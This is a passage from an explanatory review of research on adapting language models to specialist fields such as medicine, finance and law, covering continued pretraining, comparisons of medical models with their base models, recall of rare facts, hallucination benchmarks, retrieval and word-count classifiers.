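Extra training might improve a model whatever the text is about, so Gururangan and colleagues included a control. They continued RoBERTa's training separately on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews. For each task, they compared a model trained on text from the relevant field with one trained on text from an unrelated field, such as reviews for the biomedical tasks. Researchers later used random facts as a similar control in work on knowledge graphs.

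| Task | RoBERTa | Relevant field | Unrelated field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine: how a chemical affects a protein | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Biomedicine: role of each sentence in an abstract | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Computer science: why one paper cites another | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Computer science: relations between terms | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| News: is the article partisan? | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
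| News: topic | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Reviews: is the review helpful? | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Reviews: tone of film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

Training on text from the relevant field gave higher scores on every task than training on text from an unrelated field, and the unrelated text usually lowered scores. So the content of the added text mattered, whereas the content of the triples injected into K-BERT and ERNIE mostly had not. The largest gain, 12.4 points, is also one of the least certain, because that test had only 139 examples and RoBERTa's score without the extra training varied a good deal between runs.

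The gains were larger in fields that were new to RoBERTa. Its original training text shared the fewest common words with the two kinds of scientific paper and many more with news and reviews. Further training made it better at predicting hidden words in biomedical papers (its average error fell from 1.32 to 0.99) but slightly worse at predicting them in news (its error rose from 1.08 to 1.16), which had already made up a lot of its training text.

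Gururangan and colleagues continued training on only the task's own training texts, with the labels removed, instead of on billions of words from the field. This took much less computing, and on five of the eight tasks it worked better than training on the whole field. Such small collections can't contain much of a field's knowledge, so at least part of the benefit must come from getting used to the kind of text in the test rather than from learning the field's facts.

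### Medical models against the models they came from

Wang and colleagues noticed that each new general model usually had a biomedical version within months. The pattern continued with the much larger Llama and Mistral models, and developers of the medical versions typically reported better scores on medical exam questions. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) doubted these reports because few of them made fair comparisons. Some developers had compared their model with one of a different size or design, or had fine-tuned their own model but not the other.

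They paired seven medical models with the exact general models from which developers had made them. The models in a pair had the same design and size and differed only in the medical training. The questions came from 13 multiple-choice tests, including medical licensing exams and university subjects such as anatomy. For each pair and test, the comparison went as follows:

1. Try up to 110 prompts on practice questions, combining 11 layouts with 10 sets of three worked examples, and keep the best prompt for each model separately.
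2. Give both models the test questions and subtract the general model's accuracy from the medical model's.
3. Draw a random sample of the test questions, as large as the test itself and with repeats allowed, and recalculate the difference. Do this 10,000 times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the differences. If they are all above zero, the medical model wins, and if they are all below zero, it loses. Otherwise the result is a tie.

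Ties are common under this rule because many of the tests are short. The medical genetics test, for example, has 100 questions. If only the medical model gets 12 of them right and only the general model gets another 8 right, the medical model is 4 points ahead. But the interval runs from about −5 to 13, so the result is a tie.

Averaged over the seven models, the medical version won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. As counts, the results were:

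| Medical model | General model | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Clinical-Camel-70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Meditron-70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 7B | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| BioMedGPT-7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0 | 1 | 12 |

(Clinical-Camel has only 11 results because it had trained on some of the questions in the other two tests.)

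The average probably overstates the harm from medical training. Two models account for 22 of the 34 losses, and the other five have 11 wins and 12 losses between them. Some losses also had little to do with medicine, because the scoring marked an answer wrong if the model repeated the list of options or chose more than one. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the models to a single option letter, the extra training mostly made no measurable difference on exam questions. Ties rose to 74.1%, losses fell to 14.7% and wins dipped slightly to 11.2%.

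### How a shared prompt changed the result

With no worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.4% of comparisons under the procedure above. They won 70.5% when Jeong and colleagues chose each prompt to suit only the medical model, gave the general model the same prompt, and counted any difference in accuracy as a win or a loss. Part of the increase comes from removing ties, since two equally good models would then each win about half the time, and the rest comes from choosing the prompt to suit the medical model.

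The effect of the prompt is clearest for Clinical-Camel, where both comparisons used the significance test. Clinical-Camel had no wins and four losses in 11 tests when each model had a separate prompt, and six wins and no losses when both models used Clinical-Camel's best prompt. Yet on one of the tests, apart from the worked examples, the two models' best prompts differed only in the punctuation around "Question" and "Answer", with asterisks and an equals sign in one and hash marks and a colon in the other.

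Developers can make this kind of mistake in good faith. They naturally adjust prompts until their own model works well, then use the same prompts for the models they compare it with. In an extended version of the study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) checked how the developers of nine medical models had tested them. Three had not compared their model with its base model, and none had tested whether the differences could be due to chance.

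### Hospital notes and fine-tuning

Exam questions don't represent everyday medical work well, so Jeong and colleagues added tasks based on real hospital notes and tested ten medical models. When the prompt included three worked examples, the medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. There were only 30 of these comparisons because most full-length notes leave no room in the prompt for examples.

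Two of the three tasks behind those figures involve working out what an abbreviation in a note stands for. This is word sense disambiguation within a single field, where medical training ought to be most useful. But on one of these tasks, none of the ten medical models beat its general counterpart after an adjustment that gave rare abbreviations the same weight as common ones. Three of the ten beat their general counterparts on the other task.

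Without worked examples, two medical versions of Llama 2 70B outperformed the original. Clinical-Camel won seven of eight tasks and Med42-v1 won six, and neither lost any. However, Llama 2 70B had not been trained to follow instructions, while both medical models had been trained partly on conversations, so they may have just been better at giving answers in the right format. When worked examples showed the format, Clinical-Camel lost two of three tasks. Med42-v1 still won two, so format can't be the whole explanation.

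Most of these medical models were trained on PubMed articles rather than clinical notes, which are full of abbreviations and grammatical mistakes. Their failure on notes is therefore weak evidence of what training on notes would achieve. ClinicalBERT had the opposite mismatch, as it was trained on notes and tested on abstracts.

Fine-tuning gave the medical models their best results. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on a test's training questions, the medical versions won 53.8% of the comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none. So the models had learned something useful from the medical text that prompts alone didn't bring out, but the average gain was only 1.6 percentage points. On tasks with hospital notes, 90.7% of the comparisons were ties. To save computation, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, and fine-tuning whole models might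 give a different result.

### A test of medical jargon

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) tested specialist vocabulary directly, comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical data. In one task, the models read a term in a sentence from a health record and chose its definition from five similar ones. In the other, they judged whether a term in such a sentence was jargon, meaning that a layperson probably wouldn't understand it.

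| Task | Guessing | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the definition | 20% | 76.1% (73.8–78.2) | 74.1% (71.8–76.3) |
| Spot the jargon | 50% | 58.8% (57.0–60.6) | 53.1% (51.3–54.9) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. They overlap on definitions, so that result gives no good reason to prefer either model. The general model was clearly better at spotting jargon. In 367 of the 368 cases where only the medical model was wrong, it had labelled an ordinary word as jargon, such as "tablet" or "addiction". Of the 197 mistakes that only the general model made, 196 were missed jargon. The medical model was also overconfident on both tasks, which matters in a hospital because staff are most likely to rely on answers given with high confidence.

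But the labels in the second task are doubtful. All the terms came from a collection in which experts had marked words they thought a reader with seven years of schooling would find hard. An automatic filter then reclassified some of them as ordinary words because their medical definition was close to a non-medical one in Wiktionary. So when the medical model labelled one of these words as jargon, its label matched the experts' original judgment. The 5.7-point gap shows that the two models separate jargon from ordinary words differently, but it is weaker evidence that the general model handles medical vocabulary better.

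Keng and Sun also looked for the source of the difference inside the models. The score that a model gives each possible answer is a sum of contributions from its attention heads and its other blocks:

score = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ

Here cⱼ is the contribution of part j, and wⱼ is normally 1. The same few parts were best at choosing definitions in both models, so fine-tuning doesn't seem to have moved the knowledge elsewhere. But fine-tuning had made some parts that favour the answer "jargon" more influential. Learning new weights wⱼ reduced two of these parts almost to nothing and raised the medical model's score on spotting jargon from 53.1% to 56.1%. The same procedure lowered the general model's score by a point.

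This result comes from a single pair of models, and UltraMedical's training differed in ways that Keng and Sun couldn't control. They tried to train their own medical version for a cleaner comparison, but it wasn't good enough to use.

### Gains in finance

Finance has produced better results. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (Faroz, 2025) describes FinPythia, a general model with 6.9 billion weights that was trained further on about 24 billion word pieces of financial text. This was only 8% of the amount used in its original training, but its accuracy on financial tasks rose by an average of 8.3 percentage points and its general ability did not decline. Bloomberg spent far more on BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights that it trained from scratch on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text.

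A newer method adds quiz questions to the training text. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *TELLME*, took 100,000 PubMed abstracts and 100,000 financial news articles and had GPT-4o-mini write questions and answers related to each. The answers had to go beyond what the passage said. After an article on a French law against high-frequency trading, for instance, a question might ask how such trading affects the volatility of markets. The idea comes from research on students, who remember material better if they take tests while learning it. The scores are averages over three tests in each field:

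| Model | Finance: before | Text only | Text and quiz | Medicine: before | Text only | Text and quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.7 | 29.1 | 33.5 | 32.2 | 32.3 | 32.6 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 32.5 | 34.3 | 35.8 | 35.5 | 35.3 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.0 | 30.0 | 33.9 | 37.6 | 37.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1 | 37.4 | 38.8 | 44.0 | 42.4 | 42.6 |

Training with the quiz raised scores by an average of 3.2 points in finance and 0.1 in medicine. In medicine, training on text alone lowered the score of every model but the smallest. The medical average fell from 37.3 to 34.4 when Kim and colleagues used the same texts and questions in two separate stages instead of mixing them.

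The financial gains, though, probably came from the models learning to do an unfamiliar task, with little change in their knowledge of finance. In one of the three tests, the model has to classify statements from the US central bank. Before training, all three Llama models scored exactly 22.04 on this test, which suggests that they were giving every statement the same answer. After training, scores rose by an average of 6.0 points on this test but only 0.3 on the finance questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions.

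Gains in very small models can be misleading. In Faroz's own experiment, training a model with 125 million weights on educational web pages raised its MMLU score by a relative 8.1%, from 23.0% to 24.9%, but guessing gives 25%.

### Letting the model choose its training examples

If a model already knows much of the new text, training it on a smaller, more carefully chosen part may work better. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *3DS*, tried this with Chinese medical questions and answers. They used two models to pick good training examples: DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, and Llama 3 8B, the model they intended to train. They then fine-tuned Llama on 5,000 examples from each selection and tested it on two medical exams.

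| Who chose the examples | First exam | Second exam |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 41.7% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3 8B itself | 43.7% | 47.6% |

The stronger model's choices made Llama worse. Examples that either model rated as hard also lowered its scores. Ding and colleagues concluded that the training examples should fit what a model already knows. Their full method first removes examples that the model itself rates as poor. It then measures how difficult each remaining example is, partly by how improbable the model finds the correct answer A to the question Q:

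difficulty = exp( −(1/n) Σⱼ log P(aⱼ | Q, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁) )

This is the perplexity of an answer with n word pieces, a₁ to aₙ. Similar measures cover the question and the model's own attempt at an answer. Choosing moderately difficult examples beat other selection methods by up to 2.97 percentage points, and a further test on legal questions supported this approach.

If fine-tuning works best on material a model already partly knows, it is a poor way to teach the model completely new facts. Those facts would have to come from earlier training on plain text or from a document supplied with the question.

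### What the base model had already read

Changes in the general models may explain why the successes of 2019 and 2020 gave way to ties in 2024. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books. Collections commonly used to train later models often include PubMed, which was also the main source for most of the medical models that Jeong and colleagues tested. Training on PubMed again may have added little, just as more news had added little to RoBERTa. Developers often don't disclose a general model's training data, so this explanation is an inference, but the fine-tuning results fit it. After fine-tuning, both Meditron models, built on Llama 2, won 75% of the comparisons on medical knowledge, while the two OpenBioLLM models, built on the newer Llama 3, won 50% and 25%.

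Size is a less reliable guide. In medicine, Kim and colleagues' quizzes slightly improved the three smaller models and made the largest worse. In finance, the largest gained the most. Measured against their base models on exam questions, the best medical model was one of the smallest, but so were two of the worst. A large model probably gains less only where its size has already let it learn the field. Small models also differ from one another. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) found that fine-tuning on health or financial data made Gemma-2 2B score 6 to 7 points worse on questions meant to elicit common falsehoods, while Llama 3.2 1B improved by about 2 points after training on legal or financial data.

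The kind of task matters more consistently. Further training helped most clearly with labelling names and relations, when the text was similar to the training text and labelled examples were available for fine-tuning. It helped much less with exam questions, and least with hospital notes when the model had trained on journal articles.

Anyone choosing a model also has to consider newer general models, not just the one a specialist version was built on. On a public ranking of medical question answering that Jeong and colleagues cite, the general Llama 3 8B scored higher than a 70-billion-parameter medical model built on the previous generation of Llama.

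## What large general models know about specialised facts, and what looking them up adds (2020–2026)

Training on PubMed exposes a general model to an enormous number of medical facts, but one exposure is seldom enough for the model to recall a fact. Most specialist facts appear in only a few documents, and the number of documents that mention a fact is one of the best predictors of whether a model can produce it.

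### Why rare facts are hard to learn

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) showed that BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered trivia questions more accurately when more of its training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Across a large set of such questions, BLOOM got 25% right when about ten documents mentioned both and more than 55% right when about ten thousand did.

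Two checks count against the possibility that questions about rare facts are simply harder. On a second set of questions, people who could see the background text did best on those with the fewest relevant training documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that had had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model did badly on them too. The document counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 matched documents that the researchers read contained enough to answer the question.

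Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure that is easier to obtain, the number of people who view a subject's Wikipedia page. They turned Wikidata triples into 14,000 questions and selected the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A model with 6 billion weights got 15% of these right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and GPT-3 got 19%. Larger models were clearly better only on popular subjects.

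Kandpal and colleagues were more hopeful about size, because larger versions of BLOOM did better on rare facts. But the improvement was so slow that they estimated a model would need between a quadrillion and a quintillion weights to match people or a strong search-based system.

Measurements on newer models confirm the effect of frequency. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined OLMo, a model whose training text is public, and reported a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that OLMo recalls it.

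Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put frequency and size into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and a program looked the references up in databases such as Google Scholar. A score of 1 means that the references are real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models of known size, the best fit was

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

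where σ is the function used in word2vec, P is the number of weights in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. S stands in for how much the training text says about it. Climate change has about 1.2 million works and school dropout prevention in rural areas has 32, so the formula predicts these scores:

| Number of weights | Climate change | Rural school dropout |
|---|---|---|
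| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the rarer topic would take about 50 trillion weights. (The formula as printed gives about 33 trillion.)

Their explanation is that a network has to hold more facts than it has separate directions to hold them in, so the facts overlap and interfere. In a simplified version, the model recalls a fact only if

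s > 1 / √N

where s is the strength of the fact's trace, which grows with its frequency, and N is the number of dimensions available for facts. More text about the fact raises the left side, and a larger model lowers the right. Smith and colleagues offer this as a motivation for the formula rather than a proof, and size and frequency together explain only 60% of the variation in scores.

Far below the threshold, models fall back on common patterns, much as Bio-LM did when it answered "pain" for rare diseases. Qwen3 8B, for example, cited work by a first author named Smith on all 24 topics.

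### Facts that a model holds but can't produce

A model may answer wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because the question did not prompt it to recall the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the source article's text up to where the answer appears, then asked it to continue the text or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if the model got more than half of its attempts right on either task.

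The test for whether the model knew a fact was stricter. The model had to answer four questions without seeing the article. Two asked for the original answer, and two gave that answer and asked for the subject instead. For example, one fact produced both "Where did Oasis play their first show?" and "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" A fact counted as known only if the model answered each question correctly in more than half of its attempts.

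GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. When the models could write out intermediate reasoning first, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show where the difficulty lies:

| | Least viewed fifth of pages | Most viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
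| Stored facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

If this is right, Kandpal's and Mallen's groups were partly measuring poor access to facts that the models had stored. But some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored after one success in two tasks but as recalled only after four successes out of four. The article's text, about a hundred words on average, may also supply clues to the answer, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. Even an obscure Wikipedia page is probably more prominent in training text than a minor court decision, so the 95% figure can't be assumed to hold for law or medicine.

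Models also recall facts less accurately when a question doesn't name its subject directly. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiong and Schütze, 2026) compared plain questions about a country's official language with questions about a traveller filling in government forms there. Across nine small open models and five languages, accuracy was generally lower on the indirect questions, though larger models usually lost less. Specialists' questions often resemble the indirect kind. A doctor, for example, describes a patient instead of asking for a database entry.

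### Tests built from a field's own writing

LAMA and BioLAMA needed databases of facts, and exam questions need experts to write them. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) builds a test for any field from its papers, without experts or another large language model. The program extracts about 300 key phrases from the abstracts, such as "disease spread", and finds sentences in the full papers that resemble each phrase. It uses word counts or TF-IDF to pick out terms typical of those sentences. Then it cuts each sentence just before such a term and asks the model being tested to continue it.

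One sentence about infectious disease stops after "in highly coupled", and the correct next word is "metapopulation". The program records where the model ranks that word in its entire vocabulary. A model that ranks it third gets a better score than one that ranks it three-thousandth, whereas LAMA's main score would count both as wrong. The program discards the best fifth and the worst fifth of the ranks before averaging, to limit the effect of extreme cases.

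For artificial intelligence, the results had a correlation of 0.99 with results on a test that people had made from a textbook. Sharma and colleagues also tried the method on economics, biology and the physics of society, but made the textbook comparison only for artificial intelligence. Their sentences came from RedPajama, a public collection of text for training language models, so some models may have trained on them. Anyone can avoid this problem by using the method to generate a new test from papers published after a model's training. However, the method measures command of a field's vocabulary as well as its facts, and a model could complete many of these sentences from common phrases alone.

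Exact matching can mark a model's answer wrong just because it is worded differently from the answer key. Asked who owns the Paris Métro station Villiers, a model may reply "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)" when the key says "RATP Group". *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same questions but prevents such mismatches by letting the model write only names from a list.

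For each question, a program collects every answer that a database gives for the same relation, such as all recorded owners. It arranges the names as a tree of word pieces. At each step the model can choose only pieces that continue a name in the tree, and after finishing one name it can stop or begin another. The model's weights stay the same. The scores below are F1, which gives partial credit for naming some of several correct answers:

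| Model and questions | Free answers | Answers from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, general facts | 32.3 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, rarer and more specialised facts | 8.7 | 32.0 |

With the list, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.0 on general facts, slightly more than the 70B version scored without it. Strict scoring can have an even larger effect in law. El Hamdani and colleagues cite an earlier test on legal facts in which Mistral 7B scored 7.8% when answers had to match exactly and 60.1% when valid variations were accepted.

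The list tidies up the wording, but it also rules out many wrong answers. Some of the gain from 8.7 to 32.0 must therefore come from making the question easier, as when Meng and colleagues let biomedical models choose from a list of names. Even so, ordinary scoring clearly understates what models know, most of all on the specialised questions.

### Knowing an answer and admitting ignorance

Most tests score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing, even though a wrong answer may seriously harm a doctor or lawyer who relies on it. AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, is designed to distinguish between the two responses. Its original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and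 colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*).

The questions have short, exact answers that only an expert is likely to know. One question is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court decision. The answer is Faulkner County. An AI program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative documents and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models get no documents or search tools, and are told that it is better to admit they don't know than to give a wrong answer.

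Another model sorts the answers into c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a not attempted. "Polk County", for example, is incorrect. Artificial Analysis then calculates three scores:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none. It is easily mistaken for the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that knew 90% of the answers and guessed wrongly on the rest would have a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 10% of its answers would be wrong.

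In late 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, 36%, but the highest net score, 4.8, because it guessed less. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score for refusing every question. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest hallucination rates, 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, so a low hallucination rate is little evidence of knowledge.

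A year later the best models knew far more. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version from October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The highest accuracy was nevertheless 68%. The three models with the best net scores differ mainly in what they do with the remaining questions:

| Model, October 2026 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score |
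|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 46 |

(The firm's published figures, put into the formulas above, give the first two accuracies, the last hallucination rate and the shares of wrong answers.)

Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

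Developers can evidently change how often a model guesses without changing its factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

No model was best in every field in 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis rescales the scores separately for each field, so they can be used to compare models within a field, but not to tell whether models know more about law than about health.

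The test keeps only questions that are hard for current models, so a score of 68% does not mean that a model knows 68% of what experts know. Earlier in the year, *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reported lower scores on another difficult test, which covered 12 disciplines and gave ten possible answers to each question. Of the 42 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest overall, with 53.2%, and led in eight disciplines.

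### How a model looks up an answer

A model that doesn't know where the farm in *Loveless v. Diehl* was can still answer correctly if a program supplies the decision. This is retrieval, and in its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Beforehand, a program splits a collection of documents, such as Arkansas court decisions, into passages of perhaps a few hundred words.
2. When the question arrives, a search program called a retriever gives every passage a score. BM25 rewards shared words, so the rare names "Loveless" and "Diehl" count for a lot. A neural retriever such as Contriever compares vectors of the question and the passages instead, so it can also match "farm" with "agricultural land".
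3. The program places the best passage, or the best few, in front of the question.
4. The model writes its answer. Through attention, the answer can draw on the words "Faulkner County" in the passage.

Looking up a fact doesn't change the model's weights. The model has to find the fact in a short text instead of recalling it, which is much closer to the labelling tasks on which biomedical models did well. If a court corrects its decision, someone can replace the document without retraining the model.

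### Answers with and without a passage

Kandpal and colleagues first tested how much a perfect retriever would help. They gave models from the GPT-Neo family the 300 words of Wikipedia surrounding each answer. This made the models much more accurate than they were without the text, with the largest gains on rare facts. The models then did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people did, probably because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simple once the text is available.

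With the top three passages from a real retriever, BM25, the models were also more accurate at every level of frequency, and again gained most on rare facts. Mallen and colleagues used only one passage per question. With a passage from Contriever, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion weights beat GPT-3 without retrieval, and GPT-3 itself improved by 7 percentage points.

Some of that benefit might come from having any relevant passage in the prompt, even one with no new facts. Mallen and colleagues' experiments include a control for this, GenRead, in which the model writes its own passage before answering the question. GenRead did little for smaller models but helped GPT-3 considerably. Like the thinking in Calderon and colleagues' tests, it may help a model reach facts it has already stored. GPT-3 still did badly on less popular subjects when using its own passages, so for those subjects the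 real documents supplied information it lacked.

### Training on the facts instead

The alternative to retrieval, which can work with a single document, is to train the facts into the model's weights. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment shows that documents in the training text cause a model to learn facts, but a few documents had little effect. Smith and colleagues' formula suggests that a topic might need about 220,000 scholarly works for a model with 70 billion weights to score 0.5, roughly 7,000 times as many as there are on rural school dropout.

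The comparison is loose, because extra publications on a topic add new facts to learn as well as repeating old ones. Smith and colleagues also compared different topics and did not add text to a model's training. Still, the comparison shows why a model may retain so little from training once on a specialist archive.

Collecting more ordinary text wouldn't solve the problem, because facts that are rare in one large training collection are likely to be rare in others too. Kandpal and colleagues compared how common facts were in five such collections and found correlations from 0.87 to 0.97.

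If too little has been written about a fact for a model to learn it, a model can generate more training text by paraphrasing a document or turning it into questions and answers. This could also help with reversed questions, because a paraphrased sentence can begin with the Boardwalk club and end with Oasis. Calderon and colleagues suggest training a model on question-and-answer pairs it has generated itself, to make stored facts easier to recall.

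Kim and colleagues made a related attempt with quizzes. The quizzes had a tiny effect on medical scores, but the final tests covered medicine in general, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method teaches particular facts.

None of these studies asked the same questions of a model trained on a set of documents and a model given those documents at question time, so they can't show how much rewriting narrows the gap with retrieval. On this evidence, retrieval is the safer choice for a fact that appears in one or two documents, as long as the retriever finds them.

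### Wrong passages and ignored ones

Retrievers often fail to find them. In Mallen and colleagues' experiment, Contriever's top passage contained the right answer for only 42% of the questions. They also recorded when GPT-3 was right with and without the passage, and from those figures one can work out how much depended on the retriever:

| Top passage | Share of questions | GPT-3 right without it | GPT-3 right with it |
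|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 42% | 51% | 84% |
| Doesn't contain the answer | 58% | 22% | 10% |

A good retrieved passage raised accuracy by about 33 points, while a bad one cut it by half. For instance, a passage about a different Arkansas farm might lead the model to name the wrong county more confidently than it would have on its own. Overall, retrieval corrected GPT-3's answers to 17% of the questions but replaced correct answers with wrong ones on another 10%.

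The first row also shows that GPT-3 still answered about one question in six wrongly when the passage contained the right answer. Some of these errors may have occurred because the answer appeared in an unrelated sentence. But a model can also answer from memory instead of using the text. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradicted memorised facts, for example by giving London as the capital of Poland. The models were more likely to keep the memorised answer when the subject was more common in training text. Larger models tended to do so more often, although the results varied a great deal between model families and also depended on the wording of the question.

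This tendency should do little harm with an obscure court case, because the model has memorised almost nothing about it. It is more dangerous when a well-known fact has changed. If doctors have used one dose of a drug for decades and a new guideline halves it, the old dose will appear throughout the training text, and a model may repeat it even when given the new guideline.

Since retrieval helps most with rare facts and can hurt with common ones, Mallen and colleagues tried retrieving passages only for subjects below a popularity threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. GPT-3 did best when it used Contriever's passages for unpopular subjects and passages it generated itself for the rest. It answered 46.5% of questions correctly, 5.3 points more than with any single method applied to every question. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights gained much less from selective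 retrieval, because they had stored so few facts that retrieval was nearly always better.

These results come from 2022 models that read a single passage. Current models can run several searches and compare the results, so their rates of harm may be quite different. But a model that controls when it searches has to detect when it lacks the answer, so a high hallucination rate is a problem for retrieval too. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low hallucination rates may suit such work even if they contain less knowledge.

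Looking facts up also requires enough knowledge to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in software usually means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other programs. A model without this knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead, and even a good retriever would then look for the wrong subject.

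## Where counting words still works (2020–2026)

BM25, the keyword search method in several of the retrieval experiments, dates from the 1990s and contains no knowledge of the world. Newer methods usually beat word counts, but in classification the margin ranges from zero to 27 points, depending largely on which of the four losses matter for the task.

### Twenty-two classification tests

Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, trained twelve classifiers on the same labelled examples from 22 data sets. Three of the classifiers used TF-IDF weights, four were BERT and similar models, and five were larger models such as Llama 3.1 8B. The scores are F1, averaged so that every category counts equally. A selection shows the range:

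| Data set | Average words per text | Best word-count classifier | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news, 90 categories | 171 | 41.5 | 41.9 | 41.5 |
| Scientific abstracts, 11 fields | 201 | 91.7 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| Newsgroup messages, 20 groups | 96 | 89.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Yelp reviews, good or bad | 132 | 94.9 | 97.9 | 99.4 |
| Medical abstracts (OHSUMED), 23 categories | 154 | 72.9 | 77.8 | 83.1 |
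| Film-review sentences, good or bad | 19 | 79.1 | 93.2 | 96.5 |
| Questions, by type of answer wanted | 10 | 68.8 | 95.5 | 96.1 |

Cunha and colleagues report that the large models beat word counts by about 7% on average. The gap appears larger in their published scores, where Llama 3.1 beats the best word-count classifier by an average of 10.7 points and RoBERTa beats it by 7.4.

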